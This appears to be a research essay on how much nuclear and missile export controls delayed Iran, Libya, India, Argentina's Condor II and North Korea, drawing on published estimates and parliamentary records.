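Kemp's explanation is that Khan's customers bought the wrong machine. Montgomery puts more weight on the customers' lack of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made an early version of this argument about bombs in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They suggested that if experienced designers died out without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", and a later team would have to do something more like reinventing them than copying them.

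Khan's drawings didn't explain design choices such as materials and dimensions, so an engineer who had to change one couldn't easily tell what problems the change would cause. Some of the parts were also used or broken. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an interest in blaming his customers, but the results support his claim.

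Hymans's work on badly managed bomb projects points to the same conclusion. A leader who interferes with his engineers can buy 10,000 centrifuges and still not have a team that can run them. On this view, Libya would have been slow whichever centrifuge it chose, whereas Kemp's explanation implies that most of Khan's customers would have done better alone.

Iraq offers a partial test. It began a secret centrifuge program in the summer of 1987 and made little progress at first. Then several experienced German engineers helped it adapt an old Urenco design, and it tested a machine shortly before the war of January 1991, about three and a half years after the program began. Kemp names Iraq and South Africa as the only countries that received technically sound foreign help early enough to speed up their programs. In both cases, the help came from experienced German engineers.

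Practical experience therefore seems to matter a great deal for a difficult machine. It matters less for the basic one, which several countries with good engineers built from published reports. Kemp is probably right about states with competent engineers and managers, and Montgomery and Hymans are probably right about Libya, but it is harder to say whose view fits Iran.

Another possible explanation is that these states had to buy abroad. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in the US Energy Department's archive, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves. Kemp answers that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran had started their own programs before getting outside help, and came to depend on it only later. Those programs might not have succeeded without help, but buying parts doesn't prove that a state couldn't have made them.

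### What the controls still cost

Even if Khan's customers would have been quicker alone, the controls may still have delayed them. Without controls, Iran would not have needed Khan. It could have looked for a commercial supplier willing to sell it complete machines with accurate drawings and spare parts, and to send engineers to train its staff. The help Iraq got from German engineers suggests that this would have been much faster. The controls therefore caused some of the delay Iran suffered from working with Khan's leftovers, though nobody has estimated how much.

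In Jenkins's summary, Kemp accepts that controls delay states by forcing them to develop the technology themselves and work through the problems that come up. His figures suggest a delay of about two years for a competent state that would otherwise have bought a finished design. A badly organized state might never manage to develop its own. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp would keep controls on high-performance centrifuges and on other routes to a bomb, where he thinks they still work.

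Export controls would hinder denied states less if those states could supply one another properly. In 2004, Braun and Chyba warned of "proliferation rings", groups of developing countries that trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, as Pakistan and North Korea did. As members learn to manufacture more, they can meet more of one another's needs and rely less on companies in the supplier cartels. Braun and Chyba expected this trade to make weapons cheaper and quicker to get, and eventually to make export controls irrelevant.

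The rings they described had not reached that point. North Korea was still trying to buy British tubes through a German company. The network that supplied Libya depended heavily on Khan, and also on European engineers and on factories in several countries. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, recommended concentrating on hubs like Pakistan, because their customers lacked the tacit knowledge to continue well without them. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, was pardoned, and was put under house arrest.

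That same year the UN Security Council required every member state to adopt export controls, which was meant to close gaps like the ones in Malaysia and Dubai. Wood and colleagues note that poor countries have trouble putting these controls into practice.

A government could be a more dangerous supplier than Khan was, because it could deliver a complete plant and send people who knew how to run it. Kemp considers Iran and North Korea the most likely sellers, and North Korea is thought to have supplied Syria with a whole nuclear reactor. Kemp also warns that if black markets are shut down, states that can't buy may go back to building simple machines at home, in programs that are harder to find.

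| Question | Iran's enrichment | Libya's enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | Mid-1980s, with the first purchases from Khan's network in 1987 | Probably the mid-1980s; Khan's deliveries began in 1997 |
| When did denial begin to bite? | No clear date; foreign governments had detected the program by January 1991 | October 2003, when Western governments intercepted the BBC China |
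| When did it reach its goal? | First complete cascade in April 2006 | Never; Libya gave up in December 2003 |
| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None in years | None in years |
| What else slowed it? | Incomplete drawings, a difficult design, and the suspension of 2003 to 2006 | Weak institutions, a lack of trained staff, and possibly a lack of commitment |

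## What did the cut-off after 1974 cost India's nuclear program?

The cut-off after India's 1974 nuclear test probably delayed one power reactor by up to about five years, and decades later it left most of the others short of fuel. It had little visible effect on the bomb, because India could already make plutonium. India had got most of its nuclear technology openly, often on generous terms, whereas Khan's customers had to buy in secret.

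### What India had received

Britain helped India with its first research reactor. Canada then supplied a larger one, CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. Heavy water is a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium, which India could mine itself. An American firm also drew up blueprints for the plant at Trombay that separated plutonium from CIRUS's used fuel, according to *Nuclear Power in India* (Ramana 2006). Between 1955 and 1974, 1,104 Indian scientists went to American nuclear facilities.

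Some Canadian diplomats realized that the CIRUS reactor might give India plutonium for a bomb, and India refused any inspection of the used fuel. Canada supplied the reactor anyway because it assumed India would otherwise get one from someone else.

General Electric then built two power reactors at Tarapur with an American loan, and the United States agreed to keep supplying their enriched fuel. Canada provided the design for two more in Rajasthan, which used heavy water and natural uranium.

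India's test of May 18, 1974 used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Within four days, Canada suspended its help with the second Rajasthan reactor and a nearby heavy water plant, according to The Hindu. Canada and the United States then led a wider cut-off, which the new Nuclear Suppliers Group made more systematic. But the cut-off had gaps. Ramana notes that Indian facilities still bought some foreign components and hired a few foreign consultants. India also spent 112 million rupees on imported heavy water between 1976 and 1978, according to government figures given to the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha 1978).

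### The second Rajasthan reactor

The two Rajasthan reactors make a useful comparison because they share a design but Canada helped India finish only the first. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee found in 1969–70, before any supplier had withheld help, that the schedules were already slipping.

| Reactor | First planned date | Later forecast, before the cut-off | Began commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
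| Rajasthan 1 | 1969 | 1971 | December 1973 |
| Rajasthan 2 | 1970–71 | 1976 | April 1981 |
| Madras 1 | 1970–71 | 1973–74 | 1984 |

Even with full Canadian support, Rajasthan 1 was about four years late. The committee blamed slow negotiations, poor coordination between ministries, and late deliveries by both Indian and Canadian suppliers. The design was also new, and Canada's first large reactor of the type was two years late.

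Three months after the test, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that Canada's withdrawal had set back Rajasthan 2 "to some extent". Her answer, printed in *Transmitter of Radio Station at Allepey* (1974), a page of replies from the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, added that even before the withdrawal the reactor had not been due until 1976. That date meant the schedule had already slipped by about five years before Canada left, and it slipped by about five more afterwards.

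Comparing the building times gives a similar result. Based on the dates in Global Energy Monitor's *Rajasthan nuclear power plant*, the first reactor took a little over eight years from the start of construction to commercial operation and the second took 13, a difference of about four and a half years.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the cut-off. The schedule had already slipped by five years, so some of the later delay would probably have happened anyway. But engineers usually build the second of two identical reactors faster, so the comparison of building times may understate the effect. The cut-off probably delayed Rajasthan 2 by several years, and five seems a reasonable upper guess.

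### Waiting for heavy water

India planned from the start to build Madras 1 without a foreign collaborator, though it used the Canadian design. Builders had finished it by July 1982, but it could not start until India had enough heavy water, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Setting up of Heavy Water Plant in Andhra Pradesh* (1982).

The government had expected this problem for 17 years. Each reactor needed over 200 tonnes of heavy water, and India's only plant in the 1960s would have taken about 15 years to make that much, at about 14 tonnes a year. The Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the nuclear program, proposed a large plant in March 1965. In 1967–68 the government budgeted five million rupees for the plant, at Kota in Rajasthan, but the department spent only 3,199 rupees. The plant opened in April 1985, according to the Heavy Water Board.

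Canada's withdrawal may have slowed the Kota plant, but officials had told the Estimates Committee that they would build it without foreign collaboration. The plants that had European help were also late. The Tuticorin plant opened in July 1978, three and a half years behind schedule, according to the Public Accounts Committee (1989). The Baroda plant opened in 1977 but kept breaking down.

India could have imported more heavy water, but it didn't want the international inspections that came with it. The government had explained in 1965 that unless India made its own, the Rajasthan and Madras reactors would all be subject to inspection. The Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* reports that India arranged secret shipments of Chinese, Soviet and Norwegian heavy water in the 1980s, which helped start the Madras reactors and Dhruva, a new plutonium-producing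 reactor. India denied receiving the Norwegian water.

The wait for heavy water at Madras had at least three causes: suppliers attached conditions, India refused them, and India's own heavy water plants were late. If suppliers had provided it without requiring inspections, Madras 1 could have started as soon as the reactor was ready. But by the time it was ready, it was already about eight years behind its 1969 schedule, so the lack of heavy water accounts for only the last year or two of the delay.

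### The uranium shortage

Tarapur's original reactors fared better than their dependence on foreign fuel would suggest. The United States eventually stopped supplying it, but other countries took over. In 2006–07 the two reactors ran at 88 and 98 percent of capacity, according to the Lok Sabha's *Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009).

The reactors that used Indian uranium did much worse. Their output fell from 80 percent of capacity in 2002–03 to 50 percent in 2007–08, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008). The auditor blamed the department's planning and said India had enough uranium in the ground.

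That last claim is doubtful for the department's full plan, which called for 10,000 megawatts of these reactors. They would need about 101,600 tonnes of uranium over their lifetimes, but only 71,159 tonnes are economically viable, according to the audit. Still, India had built just over a third of the planned capacity by 2007, so the immediate problem was extracting the uranium.

Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009) describes how badly the department planned its uranium supply. In August 2000, one of its own committees predicted a fuel shortage from 2003–04. The department still got approval for four more reactors, at a cost of 63.5 billion rupees, without clearly warning the cabinet. Surveyors had finished exploring a good deposit at Domiasiat in 1992, but the state mining company took 12 years to write its project report, and local people opposed the mine. Meanwhile, 93,000 tonnes of ore from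 other mines was waiting to be processed because the mill was too small.

Poor planning and the denial of uranium imports were both necessary for India's shortage. If India had opened its mines on time, it would have needed fewer imports, and if it could have bought uranium freely, as most countries with reactors can, the late mines would have mattered much less.

### Self-reliance and its price

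Indian officials and journalists often argue that the cut-off made the country self-reliant. Business India (1993) credits the embargo with considerable progress in instruments and in adapting the Canadian reactor. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, lists other achievements. India has built largely home-made reactors since Madras, enlarged the design from 220 to 700 megawatts, and built its own centrifuge plants. It also became an exporter of heavy water, agreeing to sell South Korea 100 tons for nearly $23 million.

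But India had chosen self-reliance before 1974. Imports were to make up about 60 percent of the cost of Rajasthan 1 but only 40 percent of the cost of Rajasthan 2. In 1969 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission defended the Canadian design, which was still unproven, as the only one that would make India self-reliant. The embargo probably made Indian industry take on some jobs sooner.

The clearest estimate of India's losses covers only the uranium shortage. The auditor put the lost generation between 2003 and 2008 at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees, or roughly $1.3 billion at the 2006 exchange rate. The lost electricity equals about 16 months of the affected reactors' output at the 2006–07 rate.

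Such totals depend heavily on how well the reactors would have run with enough fuel. The government told the Lok Sabha that India had lost 7.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10, assuming that the reactors could have run at 85 percent of capacity. In an earlier answer, in 2009, it had assumed 68.5 percent, and the losses it listed for April to November add up to about 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours. Scaled up to a full year, that is still less than half the later figure.

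India could also have made electricity in other ways. Ramana, D'Sa and Reddy compared two Indian heavy water reactors with a new coal plant and found coal cheaper under realistic assumptions, so the reactors India never built may have cost it little. But idle reactors were a real loss because India had already paid for them.

The cut-off explains much less of the program's failure to meet its targets. In 1954 Homi Bhabha, the program's head, promised 8,000 megawatts by 1980, but India had only about 600 in 1979–80. Even if all four Rajasthan and Madras reactors had started on time and run alongside Tarapur, the total would have been about 1,200 megawatts. Tellis finds "much truth" in the department's complaint about sanctions, but he also blames high capital costs, stingy governments, design faults, and the habit of building reactors one or two at a time. Ramana is more critical of the department,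 arguing that sanctions let it present routine work as heroic and blame foreigners for its failures.

### The bomb, and the 24 years between tests

India didn't test again until May 1998. The delay was mainly a political choice, because India already had what it needed to build a bomb when the suppliers cut it off. It had the CIRUS reactor, a plant to separate the plutonium, and a device that had worked, and none of them was under inspection. During the embargo, India increased its plutonium supply by adding a second reactor, Dhruva.

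The uranium shortage didn't threaten the weapons program much either. Ramana estimates that in 2006 CIRUS and Dhruva needed about 35 tons of uranium a year, out of a total Indian requirement of 475 tons. India was mining less than 300 tons, so it could run both reactors at full power and leave the power stations short of fuel, which is roughly what happened.

The cut-off may have made India's later weapons harder to develop, and the Dhruva reactor needed smuggled heavy water. But neither problem would have stopped India from repeating its 1974 test. Fear of economic sanctions may have helped persuade its leaders to wait, but any delay that fear caused would not be an effect of the cut-off.

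The effect on India's submarine reactor is harder to judge. The reactor took decades to develop, and a political decision not to test can't explain that. India hadn't received a submarine reactor from anyone before 1974, so suppliers' refusal probably delayed this project more than the bomb. It is hard to say how much more, because the same establishment was slow at other new designs. In 1971 it began a small breeder reactor, a type meant to produce more plutonium than it uses, and expected to finish in 1976. The reactor first ran in 1985, and a fuel-handling mistake in 1987 took two years to fix.

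The sanctions that followed the 1998 tests had little effect on India's nuclear organizations. Work on power reactors continued much as before, according to the Centre for Air Power Studies' *India's Nuclear Power Journey*. The Department of Atomic Energy's budget rose from 18.4 billion rupees in 1997–98 to 55 billion in 2006–07, more than doubling after inflation.

### What the 2008 waiver changed

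In July 2005 the United States and India agreed to reopen nuclear trade if India separated its civilian program from its military one. An Indian official told the BBC at the time that India was "desperate" for fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rules for India in 2008, although India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

India's gains after the waiver are a rough measure of what denial had held back. Fuel supplies improved quickly. Indian reactors ran at about 50 percent of capacity in 2008–09 and 61 percent in 2009–10, and by 2011–12 the government's estimate of lost generation had fallen by more than 40 percent. New Indian mines and mills also helped, so imports account for only part of the improvement.

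Construction stayed slow. In 2018 a minister promised 13,480 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2024, but India reached only about 7,500. World Nuclear News' *Indian government takes steps to get nuclear back on track* reports that Indian manufacturers were late with critical equipment for four new reactors. American companies could now sell to India but stayed away, largely because of disputes over financing and accident liability. By this point, at least, supplier countries' refusal to allow sales was not the main obstacle to building reactors.

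In return, the suppliers later got international inspection of 14 of India's 22 operating reactors, the only ones that may use imported uranium. But importing fuel for those reactors leaves more Indian uranium for the others, including any that make plutonium for weapons.

The waiver also shows how much a cartel's rules depend on its strongest member. The group exempted India, whose test had led to its creation. Gupta and Ramana attribute the deal to the Bush administration's wish to bring India into its geopolitical strategy. Another determined state could reasonably conclude that it might keep its bomb and be forgiven if it became useful enough to Washington. But India waited 34 years, and most states are less valuable as allies.

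| Question | Power reactors | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | 1948; work on the first power station began in 1964 | 1964, by Hymans's count |
| When did denial begin to bite? | May 1974, when Canada suspended its help | May 1974, after the first test |
| When did it reach its goal? | Rajasthan 2 in April 1981 and Madras 1 in 1984; national targets never met | First test in May 1974; tested again in May 1998 |
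| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None in years; the dates suggest up to about five for Rajasthan 2 | None in years; probably little |
| What else slowed it? | Late suppliers, poor planning, shortage of money, slow mines, and refusal of inspections | Political decisions not to test |

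## Did the missile regime slow anyone down?

The Missile Technology Control Regime helped end several missile programs, and it probably delayed India's first home-made cryogenic rocket engine by nine or ten years. It had much less effect on the states that most wanted missiles. India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all kept building them, and those that needed foreign help could often get it from China, North Korea or Russia.

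### Condor II

The regime's best-known success is Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq tried to build together in the 1980s. Argentina wanted a longer-range missile after it lost the Falklands War in 1982. France had cut off arms sales during the war, leaving Argentina with only five Exocet missiles, which made a home-built weapon more attractive.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research group, Condor II was supposed to carry 500 kilograms about 1,000 kilometers, more than three times the range at which the regime's strictest rule begins. Egypt and Iraq wanted a missile that could reach Israel. Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, Egypt used its good relations with Washington to help get technology, and Argentina hosted the factory.

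About twenty firms and more than 150 engineers from Western Europe contributed to Argentina's missile. The West German company MBB worked on guidance and provided most of the technical expertise. SNIA-BPD of Italy supplied motors, Sagem of France guidance systems, and MAN of West Germany mobile launchers. The Federation of American Scientists adds that over a dozen American firms were directly involved. By 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes, but it never flight-tested the missile.

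The partnership broke up within about two years. In 1988 the United States charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials for the project. Egypt's president dismissed his defense minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq, short of money after its long war with Iran and a dip in oil prices, stopped paying the same year.

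Argentina was left with a missile whose guidance system didn't work properly. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that continuing alone would have cost the country at least $6.6 billion. Inflation had reached 40 percent a month, and Argentina was $2.2 billion behind on its foreign debt. In September 1989, American officials told the new president, Carlos Menem, that Argentina risked losing US credits if it kept the program. A year later he told President Bush that he had shut it down. By 1993 Argentina had agreed to tear down the plant, and in return the United States authorized sales of advanced computers and nuclear technology that year.

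American officials gave the regime much of the credit. NTI (2010) quotes Robert Walpole, who had followed the project at the State Department, telling the Senate in 1999 that the regime and US efforts "worked extremely well". But Argentina already had much of what it needed when the regime began in 1987. The suppliers had signed their first contracts between 1982 and 1984, and Argentina had finished the factory by 1986.

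The regime's refusals may still have made the guidance problems harder to fix. The US case against Helmy probably did more damage, since it drove Egypt out and, according to the historian Owen Sirrs, broke up the supply network. That case also enforced export controls, but under American law, and prosecutors could have brought it without the regime. Even with willing suppliers, Argentina could hardly have afforded to finish the missile after Iraq left. Money and American pressure seem to have mattered more than the regime's refusals.

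Condor II's partners also remained interested in missiles after the project ended. In *Looking Back*, a skeptical review in Arms Control Today, the security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu says Iraq left to pursue an ambitious program of its own, which took a war and several years of UN inspections to dismantle. Intelligence sources reported in 2001 that Egypt was still working on missiles, with German parts obtained through North Korea.

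Iraq went without Condor II, however, and used modified Scuds instead. Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst, argued that Condor II would have been harder to detect and intercept.

### Space launchers in Brazil and India

Brazil's satellite launcher, which also fell under the regime's presumption of denial, is a less clear case. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, credits diplomacy based on the regime's standards with helping to end two Brazilian missile programs in the early 1990s. But Brazil kept its satellite launcher and was preparing to launch it in late 1997.

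Brazil joined the regime in 1995, and some analysts think it did so to get space technology. If they are right, suppliers' refusals to sell that technology had hurt Brazil enough to change its policy. The refusals probably also slowed Brazil's launcher, but no one has worked out by how much.

The dates are much better documented in India's dispute over a rocket engine. India needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquefied gases kept extremely cold and gets more out of each kilogram of fuel, to put heavy communications satellites into high orbit. The American company General Dynamics offered the technology at a price India couldn't afford. The Soviet space program was short of money, and in January 1991 the Soviet firm Glavkosmos agreed to supply two engines, along with the drawings and materials to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees.

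The United States objected that the regime barred such a sale whatever the engines were for, although neither India nor the Soviet Union was a member. It threatened both sides with trade penalties. The compromise was a new contract under which Russia would sell India seven finished engines but not the technology. *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, by Prasad, Jishnu K and Girish Kumar R, dates the compromise to 1994.

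India's new rocket first flew in April 2001, with a Russian engine. By the end of 2010 India had used six of the seven Russian engines, and two of those flights had failed. India's own version of the engine failed on its first flight, in 2010, and succeeded in 2014.

Prasad and colleagues emphasize that India took about 20 years to fly an engine of its own. The delay caused by the missile regime must be shorter than that, because India would have needed years to learn to build the engine even with Russian help.

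The original contract gives a rough baseline. It included two finished engines, so India would have needed to build its own for the rocket's third flight. That flight, in September 2004, used one of the extra Russian engines. If the promised drawings would have let Indian factories make a working engine by then, the denial delayed them by nine or ten years.

This estimate could easily be off by a few years. India had trouble reproducing the Russian design even with finished engines to study, and drawings alone might not have solved that, in which case the delay was shorter. The delay may also have been longer, because the rocket itself might have flown before 2001 if the two sides hadn't spent about three years getting from one contract to the next.

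The compromise also limited the harm to India, which could launch satellites with Russian engines while it developed its own. The denial therefore mainly prolonged India's reliance on Russia. CoCom, by contrast, probably hurt Soviet computer users more than Soviet engineers.

### Did the engine matter for missiles?

American officials feared that the engine technology would help India build long-range missiles. India had tested its Agni missile in 1989, two years before the Glavkosmos deal, and Agni didn't use a cryogenic engine. Cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because crews must load the very cold fuel shortly before launch.

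Suppliers had also sold India much of the technology Agni needed. Prasad and colleagues cite an American study that found important parts of the missile came from technology India had imported in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly from the United States and West Germany.

Prasad and colleagues still argue that the lost deal constrained and delayed India's long-range missiles. Their evidence is that India paused work on Agni and held off deploying the shorter-range Prithvi. But both decisions look like responses to American pressure, since neither missile needed a cryogenic engine. By 2018 India had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometers.

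Almost all of the delay from the engine dispute therefore fell on a civilian launcher. The regime may even have strengthened the case for Indian missiles. In an official justification that Sidhu quotes, one aim of the missile program was to develop critical components at home so that foreign embargoes would do less harm.

### Chinese and North Korean sales

China was outside the regime and sold missiles to states that the regime's members refused to supply. In 1988, a year after the regime began, China shipped long-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. In the early 1990s, the main dispute was over China's M-11, a short-range missile that Pakistan wanted.

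Experts disagree about whether Pakistan got M-11 missiles from China. Spector lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer them as one of the regime's successes, while Sidhu lists them among the missiles that China shipped to Pakistan. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, reports that the US National Intelligence Council later concluded that Pakistan had Chinese M-11s. This supports Sidhu and suggests that a supplier's promise not to sell missiles is weak evidence that the buyer didn't get them.

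Washington also had a reason not to settle the question. Under US law, a finding that China had sold complete missiles would have required heavy sanctions. The United States imposed lighter sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over sales of missile components. When the intelligence council reached its conclusion about complete missiles, the State Department said that an intelligence judgment wasn't necessarily enough to trigger the heavier sanctions. Ellis thinks the Clinton administration put trade with China first.

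According to Spector, China promised to stop missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but Chinese firms kept selling missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. American officials usually blamed weak enforcement in a huge economy and hesitated to accuse Beijing of breaking its promises on purpose, but buyers got the technology either way.

North Korea, which built most of its missile business outside the regime, became an important secondary supplier. In 1998 Pakistan tested the Ghauri, a close copy of North Korea's Nodong missile. In June 1999 Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship and reportedly found machine tools, missile parts and Scud blueprints in 148 crates labeled as water purification machinery. North Korea said the cargo was going to Malta, but Ellis thinks it was probably going to Pakistan.

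North Korea reportedly earned between $100 million and $500 million a year from exporting Scuds. In March 1999 it offered to stop exporting missiles for three years if the United States paid it $1 billion annually. That was at least twice what it was thought to earn, so it was probably an opening bid. Still, the offer shows that North Korea sold missiles for money, and Western refusals to sell gave it more customers. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* argued that tighter enforcement among members would mostly increase profits for sellers outside the regime.

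Joining the regime didn't reliably stop a country from selling missile technology either. Russia joined in 1995. In 1998, customs officers in Azerbaijan seized 22 tons of special steel bound for Iran, allegedly from Russia, and in September 1999 the National Intelligence Council still called Russia's missile help to Iran significant.

The United States tried to get Russia to show restraint by letting it launch foreign satellites, with each launch worth about $50 million to $100 million. It also gave Russia intelligence about suspicious deals. Russian security officers did block some transfers. The American envoy Robert Gallucci saw steady progress until the summer of 1998, but by January 1999 he thought progress had stopped.

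### Two readings of the record

Spector argues that the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons has been "suppressed to a remarkable degree". He counted only ten states in 2018 with both powerful missiles and such weapons. A few more had the missiles alone, and the great majority had neither. Sidhu, reviewing the regime's first twenty years, called its success in limiting those weapons "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

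Sidhu and Spector disagree less than this suggests, because they emphasize different states. Sidhu stresses India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and says even the regime's keenest supporters admit that it did little to slow their programs. Spector calls the growth of the same five programs the regime's most serious setback. Neither claims that the regime delayed these determined states for long.

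Spector and Sidhu disagree mainly about why other states gave up. Spector's list includes Taiwan's launcher in 1990, South Africa's rocket in 1994, and the old Soviet missiles that several East European countries destroyed. He accepts that outside events, such as changes of government and the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped in nearly all these cases, but argues that the regime gave diplomats a standard to push for when those events created an opening. Sidhu says the embargo was at most one contributing cause, and that domestic politics and improved regional security mattered at least as much in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa.

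Arms Control Today's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* gives the regime more credit than Sidhu does, but not for denying technology. It argues that states such as Argentina, Brazil and Taiwan could have continued their missile programs but stopped because of a growing norm against spreading missiles. If that is right, the regime could have helped, as Spector says, even though its refusals to supply technology may have delayed programs very little.

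Spector's map of the world is also weak evidence on its own. Most of the countries without missiles never tried to build them, and nobody knows how many would have tried without the regime.

Some of the successes were also temporary or partial. Sidhu points out that Taiwan and South Korea dropped ballistic missile programs but then developed advanced cruise missiles. South Korea accepted American limits on its missiles in 1979, but Washington relaxed them in stages and removed them in 2021. In *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Alberque and Wright (2021) count three states with cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 in 2021.

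Mistry's studies of individual programs suggest that the regime had more than a minimal effect. In *Containing Missile Proliferation*, he finds that several regional powers had to hold back their missile plans in the regime's first decade, but that North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel later tested medium-range missiles. Elsewhere he lists Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Taiwan, South Korea and Egypt as states that cut back under a mix of technical restrictions and political and economic pressure.

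The break after the first decade is less clear than that, though. India tested Agni in 1989 and North Korea tested the Nodong in 1993, so two of the five determined states were making progress while the regime was supposedly at its most effective. The Cold War also ended in that decade, and several of the other states changed governments, which would have made any arms control policy look more effective than it was.

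In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry concludes that the regime may weaken a state's determination for a time but can't prevent it from eventually building missiles. This conclusion fits the cases better than Spector's praise or Sidhu's dismissal. Alberque and Wright similarly argue that the regime causes delay and raises costs, but that a state willing to pay "likely will succeed". None of them says how many years the five determined states lost.

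### Russia, drones and the regime today

Russia and Ukraine are both members of the regime, and Russia has remained one since invading Ukraine. As in the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia can block any change to the control list. It also chaired the regime until October 2022, eight months after the invasion began. Brockmann and colleagues report that some coordination between Russia and the Western members broke down completely in that period, while other work continued.

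Russia, a member of the regime, also now buys weapons from two of the countries whose programs its fellow members most want to slow. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by the American defense analyst Tom Karako, notes that Iran and North Korea supply Russia with large numbers of missiles and drones.

The United States has loosened its controls on drones. The regime covers large drones because they can carry the same weapons as missiles, but many countries now want them for ordinary military use, and China will sell them. The United States proposed easier rules for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour. When the other members didn't all agree, the first Trump administration adopted the change alone.

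In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve exports of missiles and large drones to certain partners, case by case. On September 15 the second Trump administration announced that it would review exports of some drones as if they were fighter aircraft, which frees them from the presumption of denial that still applies to missiles.

Karako wants the United States to go further and sell missiles to close allies more freely. He argues that American restraint mostly helped drone makers in Turkey, Israel, South Korea and China. The argument is fairly strong for drones, because buyers have plenty of other sellers. Ukraine, for example, was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. The argument is weaker for long-range missiles, which fewer countries can make. Alberque and Wright warned in 2021 that members reinterpreting the rules on their own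 was probably the start of a wider retreat from the presumption of denial, and the American changes since then suggest such a retreat.

| Question | Condor II | India's cryogenic engine |
|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | 1982–1984, with the first supplier contracts | January 1991, with the Glavkosmos contract |
| When did denial begin to bite? | 1988, when the United States charged Helmy | By 1994, when the new contract left out the technology |
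| When did it reach its goal? | Never; Argentina shut it down in 1990 | 2014 |
| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None; the partners abandoned it | None; Prasad and colleagues give about 20 years for the whole effort, and the dates suggest a delay of nine or ten |
| What else slowed it? | Loss of Iraqi money, Argentina's debt, American pressure, and guidance problems | Difficulty reproducing the Russian design, and a failed first flight |

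## How did North Korea succeed with almost no suppliers?

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017. It chose technology that needed few imports, bought much of what it still needed through Chinese firms, and kept working for decades, even through a famine. Suppliers' refusal to sell probably delayed its first bomb by a few years at most. A deal with the United States that froze its reactors from 1994 to 2002 probably delayed it for longer.

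### A reactor from published literature

North Korea built its own small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of the capital. Work began around 1980 and the reactor started up in 1986, while Pakistan had no uninspected reactor until 1998. Braun and Chyba report that the design probably follows a British type from the 1950s, and that North Korean engineers worked from published technical literature. The reactor burns natural uranium, which North Korea mines, and needs neither enriched fuel nor heavy water, which suppliers could have withheld.

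North Korea had some early help from the Soviet Union, which supplied a research reactor in the 1960s and trained North Korean scientists, long before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed.

North Korea began separating plutonium in 1989, and in 1992 international inspectors discovered that it had diverted several kilograms. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It shut down its reactor, stopped reprocessing, and stopped building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors. By then, according to published CIA estimates, North Korea had extracted enough plutonium for at least two bombs.

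The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea dismissed the inspectors that December and restarted the reactor in March 2003. Unnamed US officials said a Chinese company had sold North Korea twenty tons of solvent for the reprocessing plant. In January 2004, American visitors saw that 8,000 used fuel rods were gone from their storage pond. North Korean scientists said they had reprocessed them all in six months, which would have yielded enough plutonium for perhaps six more bombs. North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006.

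North Korea was also enriching uranium, starting with centrifuges from Khan's network. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon. His hosts said that it held 2,000 centrifuges and that they had begun building it in April 2009. Iran took about 19 years from its first purchase to run 164 machines, so North Korea had probably practiced elsewhere first.

North Korea is still adding enrichment capacity. The IAEA found signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, began enriching uranium in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that builders had finished the outside of another extension at Yongbyon by late October. Inspectors have had no access since 2009, so the agency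 relies on satellite images and open sources.

Estimates of the number of North Korea's warheads vary a lot. SIPRI put the total at 60 in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and estimated that the country had material for at least 30 more (The Korea Herald, *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*). In August, South Korea's defense minister told lawmakers that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, a day after President Trump had said 57 (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026).

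### From Scuds to intercontinental missiles

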